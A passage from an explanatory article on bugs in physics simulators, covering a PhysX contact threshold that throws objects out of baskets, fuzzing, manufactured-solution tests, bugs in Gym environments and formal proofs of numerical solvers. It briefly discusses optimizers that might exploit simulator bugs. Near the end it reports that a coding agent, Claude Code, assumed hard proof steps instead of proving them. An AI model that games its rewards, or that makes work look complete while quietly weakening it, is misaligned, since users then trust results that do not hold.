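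PhysX finds the distance between two solid pieces with a method called GJK. The method builds small triangles from points on the two shapes and uses them to work towards the closest pair of points. A very thin triangle can cause trouble with rounding, so PhysX discards any triangle that it considers degenerate. For a triangle with corners a, b and c, the test in version 5.3.1 is

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

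The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area, with lengths in metres. The right side, about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, is a standard measure of rounding in single precision. For a right-angled triangle whose two short sides both have length s, the left side is s⁴, so PhysX discards every such triangle with s below about 1.86 cm. Triangles this small are common on the wall of a basket.

After PhysX discards a good triangle, its search for the two closest points stops too soon and returns the wrong pair. The next step can then pick the wrong face of the wall and report the gap plus the wall's thickness as an overlap.

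Version 5.4.0 of PhysX uses 2⁻⁴⁶ instead, which lowers the limit on s to about 0.35 mm. The researchers ran the contact code outside the simulator on recorded positions. The old threshold reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced, and the new one produced none. Four contacts where the pieces really overlapped kept their depth. For the four false contacts from the can task, they also tested the only other change that version 5.4.0 made to this routine, and it removed none of them.

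This is an implementation bug, and it is much easier to classify than the earlier cases. The distance between two shapes has one correct value, which cannot depend on whether the user measures in metres or centimetres. But the test would keep a triangle with sides of 1.8 cm if the lengths were in centimetres and discard it if they were in metres. An error of 2 cm is also far larger than rounding can explain, and the code fails to do what GJK is supposed to do. It is a bug even though the programmer may have typed exactly the number they intended and a tolerance for rounding is normal in such code.

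#### What the repair changed

Zhou and colleagues changed only this constant in a copy of the simulator and ran new episodes. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA's successes rose from 89 to 98 out of 100 episodes, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. On 39 other tasks, its successes barely changed, from 721 to 719 out of 780.

The fall in artifacts is convincing, but the rise in successes is less certain on its own. The two sets of 100 episodes shared 83 starting scenes. Eight of these scenes led to success only in the repaired engine and two only in the original, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. A second policy, HyVLA, provides stronger evidence. Over 300 episodes in each engine, its successes rose from 269 to 290 and its episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to 1.

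The researchers also compared how five policies ranked in simulation and on a real robot. HyVLA ranked first in the original engine but fourth on the robot. Repairing the engine raised the correlation between the simulated and real rankings from 0.40 to 0.97. This improvement is encouraging, but each policy had only 30 trials on the robot, and the top two differed by a single success.

#### The speed at which PhysX separates bodies

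The threshold explains why PhysX detected an overlap, but not why the can left so fast. PhysX treats contact as a hard constraint and normally removes an overlap within one step. Its documentation warns that bodies which start out overlapping may separate violently, and recommends limiting the speed at which they separate. MuJoCo's softer contacts remove an overlap over several steps. When Zhou and colleagues started the can in 300 positions, nearly all of them overlapping the basket, PhysX with RoboTwin's settings threw it out in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. A stiffer contact setting raised MuJoCo's figure to 42%, so the result depends on the settings as well as the engine.

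Removing an overlap in one step is a documented design choice, and it can cause unrealistic motion even when the contact is real. In another test, a heavy cube landed on a light one and the two overlapped by up to 32 mm. PhysX shot the light cube out at 63 m/s, nearly five times the highest speed any object in the scene could have reached by falling. The smaller threshold made no difference. The same cubes came to rest in Rigid IPC, a simulator that guarantees no step will end with bodies intersecting.

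Limiting the separation speed rescued 18 of the 21 failures when the researchers switched it on just before the artifact, but keeping a limit of 1 m/s for whole episodes helped on some tasks and hurt on others. LingBot-VA improved from 67 to 81 successes out of 90 on the can task and succeeded every time on both bowl-stacking tasks. However, it fell from 18 successes out of 20 to 10 on placing various objects in a basket, and from 15 to 10 on opening a microwave. HyVLA fell from 19 out of 20 to 10 out of 22 on the basket task. The researchers did not establish why these tasks became harder, but the limit also slows the removal of real overlaps, perhaps including those between a gripper and the object it holds.

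By contrast, LingBot-VA still scored 20 out of 20 on that basket task with the repaired threshold. The repair removed contacts that should never have existed, whereas the speed limit changed how the engine handled every contact.

SimuGuard also found errors that come from neither the threshold nor the separation speed. In LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting scenes put objects inside the floor or a table, by as much as 37.7 mm. MuJoCo pushed them out at up to 1.83 m/s before the policy began to act. The engine worked as intended, but the input data were wrong. This made little difference to the score because the objects had come to rest before the robot moved. In RoboLab, which uses PhysX, some objects stuck to an open gripper or passed through it, and the researchers have not found the cause.

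#### Harm without exploitation

The false contacts mostly harmed the policies. On the container tasks, LingBot-VA failed in 40 runs with an artifact and succeeded in 19, sometimes because the can happened to land back in the basket. When the researchers replayed those 19 successes with the ejected object's speed limited for a fraction of a second, 10 became failures. The replay repeated movements that the policy had made in response to the flying object, so these failures do not show that the policy had benefited from the error.

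Zhou and colleagues studied how benchmarks evaluate policies and did not train any policy to exploit the false contacts. Their results do not show that LingBot-VA or HyVLA had learned to cause these contacts. A search rewarded for throwing a can as far as possible might well exploit the basket's thin wall, but they did not test this.

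## How many simulator bugs testing finds, and what it misses

Zhou and colleagues found the PhysX threshold because a can flew out of a basket, but most wrong results are harder to notice. A programmer testing a sorting program can easily check whether the list is in order. People run a simulator because they don't know what the system will do, so they usually have no right answer to compare with. They need some other test oracle, which is a way to judge whether the output is correct, and their choice determines which bugs they can find.

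*Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) ranks four kinds of check by strictness. In the weakest, an expert judges whether the output seems right, as the supervisor did with the flying robot. The second measures the error against a known solution to see whether it is small. The third tests whether the error shrinks as the steps get finer. The strictest, the order-of-accuracy test, checks whether it shrinks at the rate that theory predicts.

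### Choosing the answer first

Few realistic problems have exact solutions to test against, so the method of manufactured solutions starts with a chosen solution. The tester picks a motion, works out which outside force would produce it under the program's equations, and feeds that force to the program. If the code is correct, the program should reproduce the chosen motion, apart from numerical error. The motion can be physically unrealistic, because the test checks only whether the code solves its equations correctly.

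Take a 1 kg cart with a drag force equal to its speed. With a push s(t), its equation is

v′ = −v + s(t)

Suppose the tester chooses v = t³. Then v′ = 3t², and the push has to be

s(t) = v′ + v = 3t² + t³

After one second the cart should be moving at exactly 1 m/s. Let the program use the trapezoidal rule, which averages the acceleration at the start and end of each step. This rule is second-order, meaning that its error is proportional to h² when the step h is small, so halving the step should divide the error by four. In general, if E₁ is the error with the fine step, E₂ the error with the coarse step and r the ratio of the two steps, the observed order is

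p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln r

The cart's speed after one second has these errors, in mm/s:

| Program | h = 0.1 s | h = 0.05 s | h = 0.025 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.16 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Drag 1% too strong | 1.07 | −1.29 | −1.87 |
| Push taken from the start of each step | −147 | −74 | −37 |

The correct program's error falls by a factor of four each time the step is halved, so p = 2. At the longest step, the program with too much drag looks more accurate than the correct one because the bug cancels part of the numerical error. Shortening the step reveals the bug, because the program's error approaches −2.07 mm/s instead of zero. The last program's error approaches zero but only halves each time, so p = 1. A tester who checked only whether the error was shrinking would have passed this program.

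This test can miss a bug if the chosen motion is too simple. If the tester had chosen a constant speed of 1 m/s, the push would also have been constant, and taking it from the start of each step would have made no difference. Testers therefore look for solutions complicated enough to exercise every term in the equations.

Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, state that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Other researchers have tested this claim by planting mistakes. *How to train your solver* (2021) put a plus sign where a fluid solver needed a minus, much like the reversed sign in Version A of the ramp. The observed order fell to zero, so finer resolution no longer improved the answer. Freno, Matula and Johnson (2020), in *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field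 Integral Equation*, used the method to detect two mistakes they had planted in an electromagnetics program, one that increased some weights by just 1% and another that only slowed convergence to first order.

The method of manufactured solutions also finds mistakes that nobody planted. Pautz (2001), in *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, applied it to Attila, a radiation transport program from Los Alamos. He found mistakes in the input routines and in the handling of boundary data, as well as a division by zero. The developers had expected their method to be third-order accurate everywhere, but the tests showed that only totals and averages over the whole problem were. One failure came from the test itself, because Pautz had at first converted the manufactured source into discrete values too crudely.

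### What manufactured solutions cannot reach

The method works best on smooth motion. The *MMS Procedure Overview* from NETL, a US energy laboratory, tells testers to choose solutions that have continuous derivatives and do not engage the program's physical constraints. Contact between rigid bodies is such a constraint, and a collision changes their velocity abruptly. Roy described the analysis of non-smooth solutions as an open research issue. A tester can therefore use the method to check gravity, drag and the motion of joints, but not collision handling, which is where Sims's jumpers and the flying can got their energy.

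The method has gaps even for smooth equations. Roy notes that it generally misses mistakes that affect only a program's speed or robustness, and that every option that changes the equations needs its own test. *Code Verification for Practically Singular Equations* (2022) shows that, for certain systems of equations, inserting the exact solution into the program's discrete equations can miss some coding errors. Solving the discrete equations and measuring the error in the answer works better.

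The method also cannot detect a modelling approximation, such as the smoothed friction in Version B of the ramp, because the tester derives the push from the same equations that the program solves.

### Random tests with physical rules

Fuzzing means running a program on many random inputs and watching for failures. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes several fuzzers that test robots' software. One of them, PHYS-FUZZ, looks for dangerous navigation inside simulators such as Gazebo, so its results depend on how accurately the simulator models collisions.

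Fuzzers commonly look for crashes, but a faulty physics engine usually keeps running and produces wrong results. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues built PHYFU to find these errors by checking simulations against two rules.

The forward rule for simulated motion is that two different starting states cannot end in the same final state if the outside forces are the same and there is no friction or chaos. PHYFU reports an error if two clearly different starts lead to nearly the same end.

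The backward rule tests the engine's gradients. PHYFU slightly changes the starting state, which also changes the final state. It then uses the gradients to adjust the starting state, trying to recover the original final state. If the gradients are right and the initial change was small enough, the difference between the two final states should shrink to almost nothing.

Errors mean little unless the inputs are physically possible. More than 70% of the robot arm poses the researchers generated at random were impossible, for instance with the hand inside a hard surface. They therefore started from a valid pose, ran the simulator forward under random forces and collected the resulting states. PHYFU gives priority to the states farthest from those that have already passed its tests, which typically uncovered 30 to 40% more errors than testing in random order.

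Xiao and colleagues tested four engines: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Stanford's Nimble, and Taichi. Each simulated bouncing balls and one scene of its own, such as a robot arm in Brax or a soft hopping object in Taichi. Their testing tool, PHYFU, generated 10,000 inputs for each of the eight settings, and 5,932 of the 80,000, or about 7%, triggered errors. Taichi also crashed 23 times, and a newer version of Nimble crashed so persistently that the researchers had to test an older one.

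These are counts of inputs, and a single bug can affect hundreds of them. With help from the developers, Xiao and colleagues had traced seven bugs by the time they published, and the developers had fixed two. Nobody knows how many bugs affected the remaining inputs.

#### Bugs in Nimble, Taichi and Warp

Nimble's bug affected the motion itself. When several objects collided at once, the contact solver applied the impulse between each colliding pair twice. Suppose that in one of these collisions, a 1 kg ball moving at 1 m/s hits an identical ball at rest, and both are perfectly elastic. The correct impulse is 1 newton-second, which stops the first ball and sends the second off at 1 m/s. Applying it twice sends the first ball back at 1 m/s and the second forward at 2 m/s, raising their total kinetic energy from 0.5 to 2.5 joules.

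Total momentum does not change in this example, because the two balls receive equal and opposite impulses, although Xiao and colleagues describe the result as a doubling of the system's total momentum. A test of momentum alone would therefore miss the error, but a test of energy would catch it. An optimizer rewarded for speed could gain a great deal by arranging simultaneous collisions.

The bugs in Taichi and Warp affected only gradients. Taichi has its own programming language, and its compiler generates the code that computes gradients. When programmers used a particular instruction to unroll loops, the compiler produced correct code for the motion but incorrect code for the gradients. Warp stores small programs that have run on the graphics processor so that it can replay them. The replay sometimes broke the chain of gradient calculations, which gave some parameters a gradient of zero.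 A zero gradient indicates that changing a parameter has no effect, so an optimizer would leave those parameters unchanged.

Bugs that produce wrong gradients, like the one in Brax, seem less likely to cause exploits than Nimble's. A wrong gradient misdirects the search but does not raise the score of a bad design.

#### What PHYFU cannot judge

The forward rule does not hold when there is friction. A block sliding on a level floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 stops after 10 cm if it starts at 1 m/s, and after 41 cm if it starts at 2 m/s. If the faster run starts 31 cm farther back, the block comes to rest in the same place in both runs, so even a correct simulator breaks the rule. Xiao and colleagues therefore switched friction off, which they call a common setting because engines do not yet support friction well. Without friction, PHYFU could not have tested either version of the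 ramp.

A simulator can also satisfy both rules and be wrong. If a programmer halved the strength of gravity by mistake, different starting states would still lead to different final states, and the gradients would be correct for the simulated motion even though that motion was wrong.

Some of the reported errors may be false alarms. The researchers chose the thresholds for "nearly the same" and "clearly different" by hand for each setting. They could not match 341 of the error-triggering inputs to any recognizable kind of error, and they treated those as possible false positives.

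Xiao and colleagues rejected comparing engines with each other because engines can legitimately differ. Roy notes that new codes often borrow from older ones, so such a comparison can also miss a mistake that both programs share.

### Failures that show on video

A viewer's sense of how objects move could also serve as an oracle. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, call existing tests inadequate because most need access to the engine's internals and look mainly for crashes. They collected 1,000 video game clips, half of which showed a physics failure, and sorted the failures into 17 categories. Violations of gravity, such as a police car hovering above a street, made up 40% of the failures, violations of Newton's laws 28%, and collision detection failures 13%.

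These percentages describe the failures that players notice and share, which favours obvious ones, such as a hovering car, over subtle ones, such as a car that brakes 5% too late. Of the 500 faulty clips, 429 came from YouTube and 54 from Reddit. The clips don't show whether the engine, the game's own code or a deliberate simplification caused the failure.

Li and colleagues then tested automated ways of spotting the failures. The best method, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with about half for guessing. Newer models may well do better, but a box creeping down the ramp at 0.06 mm/s would still be hard to spot because it moves less than 2 mm in a 30-second clip.

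### Planting bugs to measure detection

PHYFU's results do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many bugs it missed. Researchers can measure a detection rate by planting bugs, but only for the kinds of bugs they think to plant.

*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) used invariants, which are relations that must hold throughout the motion, as its oracle. For example, the position of a rigid arm's fingertip must match its joint angles, and a frictionless pendulum's total energy must stay constant. The researchers rebuilt two standard training tasks, the two-link pendulum Acrobot and the two-joint arm Reacher, and planted 15 faults, one at a time. These included a link with a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0, a missing term in the equations of motion and two swapped observations.

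With noise-free data, the check caught all 15 faults and identified the relation that each one broke. It raised no false alarms on two correct simulators. In the seven cases where a parameter had the wrong value, it also identified the parameter. With a little noise added to the observations, it caught 12 of the 15 faults and identified two of the seven parameters.

Numerical error can hide a bug from this kind of test. Acrobot's normal time step is 0.2 seconds, which makes its energy drift by about 0.36%. That drift is larger than the violation a 30% error in one of the parameters would cause, so at this step the check located none of the parameter errors the researchers tried. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, it located errors as small as 0.1%.

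This method has trouble with contact too. It found no usable relations for Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that run along the ground, and the researchers say that contact-heavy locomotion is outside its scope.

They also compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven tasks and found no change in the simulated physics. In one task, a double pendulum balanced on a cart, two releases seemed to disagree widely. The difference after the first step was only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the size of a rounding error, but the chaotic motion multiplied it by ten every 32 steps. Anyone who looked only at the end of the run would have reported a bug that did not exist. Comparing releases also cannot reveal a mistake that is present in all of them.

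#### What a training curve hides

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that whether an agent learns in an environment is an unreliable test of that environment, though many users rely on it. They gave an agent an extra reward based on the system's energy, and it learned just as fast when they calculated that energy from a model with a 100% error in a mass.

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often faults fail to show up in training curves. They corrupted data passing between a simulated environment and the program training the agent, for example by replacing an observation with zeros or repeating the previous reward. When they corrupted at most 10% of the values, a test of whether the agent's score had improved enough caught at most 10% of faulty runs, and comparing the final score with those of ten normal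 runs caught at most 21%.

Corrupting every value was easier to detect but could still mislead. In one task the best possible score is 0, so when the researchers replaced every reward with zero, the training log showed a perfect score, although the agents' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639.

Recording every step on both sides and comparing the records caught all 585 faulty runs where the researchers tried it. In one task, this added a median of 3% to the training time. The comparison must catch faults of this kind, because each one makes the two records differ. It can't detect a mistake inside the simulator, because both sides would record the same wrong motion.

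Gou and Lu also found a real bug in Gymnasium, a standard library of training tasks. In one mode of version 1.3, the statistics for nearly every episode left out the first reward and gave a length one step too short. Version 1.4 fixed this.

### Bugs in standard environments

Obvious bugs can last even in widely used simulated tasks. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of papers have used the MuJoCo robot tasks in OpenAI's Gym and its successor, Gymnasium. In *Ant*, a task with a four-legged robot, the agent receives 111 numbers at every step, and 84 of them are supposed to describe contact forces. On GitHub, pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that all 84 were always zero with MuJoCo 2.0, although the robot was standing on the ground. Another user found the same problem in *Humanoid*.

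The maintainers' answer was to stay with the older version of MuJoCo. On 4 February 2022, *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reported that contact forces had stayed at zero through 10 million random steps with MuJoCo 2.1. By then, Gym's instructions were to install that version. A later code change closed the report.

The effect on training is uncertain. Users in the first discussion agreed that scores from different MuJoCo versions were not comparable, and one worried that an algorithm might beat another only because the forces were missing. A Gymnasium maintainer had claimed that agents performed worse when the observations included contact forces, but withdrew the claim in December 2022, in a discussion that Lightrun reproduces. The comparison had not accounted for a penalty on contact forces, which also changes the score.

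In *Walker2d*, a two-legged robot's right foot had a friction coefficient of 0.9 and its left foot 1.9, so with the same weight on each, the left could push about twice as hard before slipping. The robot models date from around 2012 and have been in Gym since 2016. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, set both coefficients to 1.9 in version 5 of the environments, released with Gymnasium 1.0.0. In its announcement, Farama gives no measured effect of this change on training, but it reports faster learning after another correction, which stopped environments from giving a bonus for a "healthy" posture when the robot's posture was not healthy.

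MuJoCo calculated friction correctly from the numbers it received, so the mismatched feet were a mistake in the input data. Manufactured solutions would not have found it, and neither would PHYFU, which leaves out friction. A simple test for it would have been to swap the two legs' starting positions and commands. If the legs are meant to be identical, this should produce the same walk with the legs swapped. Checking a relation between two runs is called metamorphic testing, and it doesn't require knowing the correct walk.

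After a standard environment is corrected, new scores may no longer be comparable with published ones. Gym's maintainers kept versions 2 and 3 unchanged, including their mistakes, so that people could reproduce earlier research. *Minari* (2026), which describes a library for sharing training data, warns that even a different simulator version can make scores incomparable. The library therefore stores the environment's specification with the data and can check the software versions.

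New errors also appear in engines that many people use and test. On 14 April 2026, according to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), the developers added a method for integrating the motion of free bodies. It was meant to conserve the energy of a spinning body almost perfectly, and it did so in empty space, but it made bodies gain energy when they touched something or moved through a fluid. The developers restricted it four weeks later, and on 27 July they replaced it with a method that slightly damps tumbling.

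In May the developers also made one of the contact solvers visit its constraints in a pseudo-random order to speed it up. The order depended on the simulated time, so the same physical state could give slightly different results at different times. They corrected this after 16 days.

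## What formal proof of a simulator has covered

Testing finds a fault like the one in MuJoCo's method for spinning bodies only if someone tries an input that triggers it. A formal proof covers every input the specification permits, and researchers have completed such proofs for a few numerical programs.

In the fullest example, *Trusting Computations* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2012) proves that a short C program solves the equation for a vibrating string to within a stated error, which accounts for both finite steps and rounding.

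### The wave equation

Both ends of the string are fixed. If p(x, t) is the sideways displacement at position x and time t, the one-dimensional wave equation is

∂²p/∂t² = c²·∂²p/∂x²

Here c is the speed at which a disturbance travels along the string. The term on the right is larger where the string bends more sharply, so a bent part accelerates in the direction that straightens it.

The program divides the string into intervals of length Δx and time into steps of length Δt. It computes the displacement of point i at step k + 1 from earlier values:

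p(i, k+1) = 2p(i, k) − p(i, k−1) + a·[p(i+1, k) − 2p(i, k) + p(i−1, k)], with a = (cΔt/Δx)²

The researchers wrote the specification as comments in the program. A tool called Frama-C then turned the code and comments into theorems that, if they all hold, guarantee that the program meets its specification. The version described in *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2011) had 149 theorems. Automatic provers proved 117 of them. The researchers proved the other 32 with Coq, a proof assistant that helps people write proofs and checks every step.

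Most of the theorems concern safety. They show that the program always finishes, never reads or writes outside its arrays, never divides by zero and never produces a number too large to store.

The method error is the numerical error the program would have if it computed with unlimited digits. The researchers proved that this error is at most C(Δx² + Δt²) for some constant C, if the steps are small enough and cΔt/Δx stays below 1 by a fixed margin. The second condition means that a disturbance travels less than one interval per step, which is necessary because the formula uses only neighbouring points.

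Rounding was harder. If every rounding error combined with the others in the worst way, the bound would be proportional to 2ᵏ × 2⁻⁵³ and would reach the size of the string's own motion after about 53 steps. In fact the errors largely cancel. A rounding error acts like a tiny extra pluck, and the formula carries it along the string like any other disturbance. If each error is at most δ, those made j steps ago add up to at most (j + 1)δ at any point. Adding these up for all the steps so far gives δ(k + 1)(k + 2)/2. The researchers proved that δ is at most 78 × 2⁻⁵², so the rounding error after k steps is at most

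78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1)(k + 2)

The bound is about 9 × 10⁻⁹ after 1,000 steps, for a string whose displacement never exceeds 1. It reaches 0.5 at 7,598,581 steps, the maximum in the specification.

The bound on the total error is the sum of the two:

C(Δx² + Δt²) + D/Δt²

where D is another constant. Halving both steps cuts the first part to a quarter but makes the second four times larger, so beyond some point finer steps make the guarantee worse. In the researchers' example, the best bound they could guarantee was about 0.02, and the actual error was about a million times smaller.

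### What the proof excludes and what it assumes

This proof bounds every part of a simulator's total error except the model error. A minus sign in front of *a*, a mistake like the one in Version A of the ramp, would have made the computed string bend further instead of straightening, and the bound on the method error would have been unprovable. A loop that ran one point too far would have made the theorem about that array access false. The proof also excludes mistakes that appear only for an unusual number of points or steps, which a tester could easily miss.

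The proof assumes that the exact solution is smooth, meaning that near every point it stays close to its Taylor polynomials of degrees 3 and 4, which match its value and derivatives at that point. A guitar string pulled aside with a pick has a sharp corner, so the theorem does not apply to it. The program would still run, but with no proven bound on its error.

Even for smooth shapes, C depends on how sharply the string bends. The researchers' example starts with a single hump, and halving its width would make C more than ten times larger. An optimizer that controlled the starting shape could therefore pick one with a far weaker guarantee, much as the search in Cheney's experiment could change the time step by choosing smaller robots.

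The smoothness assumption is a serious obstacle for robotics because collisions change velocity abruptly. In Brax's scheme, the position error of a bouncing ball shrinks only in proportion to the time step rather than its square.

A few parts of the proof were not machine-checked. Mathematicians proved one lemma about the spread of rounding errors on paper, because formalizing it would have been too much work. The functions that allocate the memory and set the starting shape have specifications but no proofs. The researchers also assumed that the processor follows the standard for floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic with a limited number of digits) and that the compiler does not change how the program rounds.

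The main part of the program is a few tens of lines long, but the proof took several person-months and over 16,000 lines of Coq, which a computer needed half an hour to check. Boldo and colleagues call the effort "huge, if not frightening" and did not plan to repeat it for other equations chosen at random.

Some of the effort went into filling gaps in textbook proofs. Mathematicians often write that an error shrinks like Δx², without specifying whether the constant in that bound is the same everywhere or depends on position. The formal proof needed the same constant everywhere, and writing it exposed faulty reasoning that the usual notation hides.

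### The real string

The proof provides no evidence that a real string obeys the wave equation. Boldo and colleagues explicitly set that question aside, and Smith's argument about proofs and models applies here. The equation describes an ideal elastic string and leaves out gravity. With no outside force, the equation keeps the string's energy constant, so a plucked string vibrates forever, while a real guitar string soon falls silent.

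If an optimizer had to design a string that was still sounding after an hour, almost any string would succeed in this simulator. The designs would fail in reality, even though the program had no bugs and its numerical error was within the proved bound.

### Later solvers

Researchers have since produced proofs for other kinds of numerical program. *Formal Verification in Scientific Computing*, a talk abstract circulated by Omohundro (2024), describes verified solvers for ordinary differential equations. These equations describe change over time alone, and they govern a robot's joints when there is no contact. The proofs cover the C program itself, including its floating-point arithmetic, and bound how far its output can be from the true solution.

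Jeannin (2024) describes a project with similar aims that includes a Coq proof of the Lax theorem. According to this theorem, for a wide class of problems, a method that fits the equation ever more closely as the steps shrink will converge to the right answer if and only if it is stable. Boldo and colleagues had recommended proving the theorem in general, since they had needed a special argument for their string.

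*Formally Verified Numerical Methods* (Appel and Bindel, 2024) splits the verification into three proofs. The first shows that the C program computes exactly the same floating-point results as a simpler mathematical description of the algorithm. The second bounds the rounding error, and the third bounds the method error.

One of their examples is Jacobi iteration, which improves a guess in repeated sweeps, as many contact solvers do. For example, the equations 4x + y = 9 and x + 3y = 5 have the solution x = 2 and y = 1. Each sweep solves the first equation for x and the second for y, using the previous values. If both start at zero, x becomes 2.25, then 1.83, then 2.02. Every two sweeps divide the error by 12, and a proof of the method error establishes a rate like this. A contact solver is harder to analyse because it must also respect inequalities, such as the rule that a floor can push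 a box but not pull it.

#### LeanLJ, LeanBET and Lanyon AI

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so people can write a program and its proof in the same language. Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs*, used it to write LeanLJ, which calculates the energy of atoms in a box. It doesn't yet simulate their motion. For two atoms a distance r apart, the energy is

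V = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

where ε and σ set the strength and range of the force. To save time, the program counts the energy as zero beyond a cutoff distance.

The researchers wrote each LeanLJ function to work with either real or floating-point numbers. They proved its properties for real numbers but ran it with floating-point numbers, in which 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3. The proofs therefore do not bound the rounding error. The energies LeanLJ computed matched reference values from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for four systems of 30 to 800 atoms.

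One of LeanLJ's theorems is that the energy is exactly zero beyond the cutoff. The energy between real atoms is not zero there, and at a distance of 3σ the Lennard-Jones formula still gives an attraction of about 0.5% of its maximum. The theorem therefore proves that the program makes a particular approximation.

The same group's *LeanBET* (2026) estimates the surface area of porous materials from measurements of how much gas they absorb. This is data analysis, not simulation, but it shows that a wrong program can meet a correct specification. The first version of LeanBET drew straight lines between data points, where the established software drew a smooth curve. The first and final versions both satisfied all the theorems, and Ugwuanyi and colleagues noticed the difference only when they compared results. The final version matches the established software to machine precision on 18 of 19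 data sets. It differs by 0.03% on the other, and the researchers do not know why.

The American company Lanyon AI lists "end-to-end formally verified" solvers for advection and diffusion on its GitHub page. They model how a substance spreads out while a flow carries it along, in one, two and three dimensions. The company does not specify in its short description whether the proofs cover floating-point arithmetic.

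| Program | What it computes | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wave equation (Boldo and colleagues) | Motion of a string | The floating-point C program and the real-number mathematics |
| Solvers for ordinary differential equations (Omohundro) | Change over time | The floating-point C program and its distance from the true solution |
| Jacobi iteration (Appel and Bindel) | Solutions of linear equations | The floating-point C program and the real-number mathematics |
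| LeanLJ | Energy of atoms | Real-number mathematics only |
| LeanBET | Surface area from measurements | Real-number mathematics only |
| Lanyon AI's solvers | Spread of a substance in a flow | Not specified |

A proof about real numbers would have missed the exploit in Feldt's evolved brakes, which relied on a force too large for the program to store, because real numbers never overflow. But attempting such a proof could have exposed the PhysX threshold that caused cans to fly out of baskets. The threshold discards triangles smaller than about 2 cm even in exact arithmetic, so anyone trying to prove that the routine returned the right distance would have failed.

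### Rigid bodies with contact and friction

None of these programs simulates colliding bodies, and it is not clear that anyone has proved a complete rigid-body engine with contact and friction correct. The first difficulty would be writing the specification, because the equations for rigid contact can have several solutions or none, and someone would have to decide what the program should compute in those cases.

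A physics engine has to work out whether two bodies overlap and by how much, and a formally verified program already exists for a related problem. In July 2026, a programmer who posts as permute announced in *Formally verified 3D CSG* a verified Lean program that computes the intersection of two solid shapes. Its specification determines the surface of the result exactly.

Engineers could also prove something weaker than full correctness, for example that no collision adds energy. Suppose two bodies of mass m₁ and m₂ meet head-on at closing speed u, and the contact solver applies an impulse J to each in opposite directions. Their total kinetic energy changes by

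ΔE = −Ju + J²/(2m), where 1/m = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂

When two bodies collide, an impulse J along their line of approach changes their total kinetic energy by J²/(2m) − Ju, where m is their reduced mass and u is their closing speed. This change is never positive if J is between 0 and 2mu. For two 1 kg balls closing at 1 m/s, m is 0.5 kg and the limit is 1 newton-second. Nimble's bug applied 2 newton-seconds, which adds 2 joules. An engine with a proof that its impulses never add energy could not have contained this bug. The proof would have to cover the combined effect of all the impulses on a body when several collisions happen at once, because that is when Nimble's bug occurred.

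### Bugs that survive a proof

The specification itself can be wrong, as in Smith's factoring example. This happened in practice in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026), which used AI systems to write and prove a theorem in Lean about the steady states of a charged plasma. The theorem is about equations and does not cover a solver. After Ilin announced the proof, the mathematician Sébastien Gouëzel found a mistake in the only line he had checked. The theorem was meant to cover smooth functions, which have derivatives of every order, but a symbol in the Lean code restricted it to analytic ones.

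A smooth function can be zero over an interval and then rise, but an analytic function cannot, because its Taylor series reproduces it near every point. The proof was valid but covered fewer plasmas than Ilin had intended, and neither Ilin nor the AI systems had noticed in ten days of work. The corrected theorem required only two or three derivatives, which made it stronger than the one Ilin had first aimed for.

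Ilin's coding agent, Claude Code, also tended to assume difficult steps instead of proving them. At one point the main theorem had 42 assumptions, but the final version needed only 12. Lean accepts a theorem with unnecessary assumptions because the proof is still valid, but the theorem then applies to fewer cases, or to none if the assumptions contradict each other. Ilin therefore added a proof that at least one plasma satisfies all 12.

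The same thing could easily happen with a physics engine. A proof might assume that no bodies overlap at the start of a run. Many of LIBERO's stored starting scenes break that assumption, so the proof would not cover them.

#### Code outside the proof

Programs also depend on code that nobody has proved correct. An early version of LeanLJ failed to read all the atoms from its input file, so it calculated the wrong energy. Tests caught this, but the proofs could not, because the proofs started from the list of atoms that the program had read. Ugwuanyi and colleagues also sometimes ran a floating-point version of a function by mistake, and Lean did not warn them that the proofs did not apply to it.

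Such bugs also occur in larger projects. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three of these systems and traces them to false assumptions, mostly about the boundary between verified and unverified code.

A dispute in cryptography concerns the same boundary. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells formally verified cryptography. A copy of the post titled *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* quotes the company's reply that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". The post is one side's account of a bitter argument. Both statements could be true if the faults were in the unverified parts of the libraries, but knowing that would do little to help a user whose software failed.

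The compiler and the hardware can also invalidate a proof. The string proof depends on double-precision arithmetic, but simulators on graphics processors often use single precision. If the rounding bound grew in proportion to the larger rounding errors, it would reach 0.5 after about 330 steps instead of 7.6 million. Bohrer and colleagues avoided having to trust a compiler by extending their proofs to machine code, but their program was a runtime monitor, which is much simpler than a physics engine.

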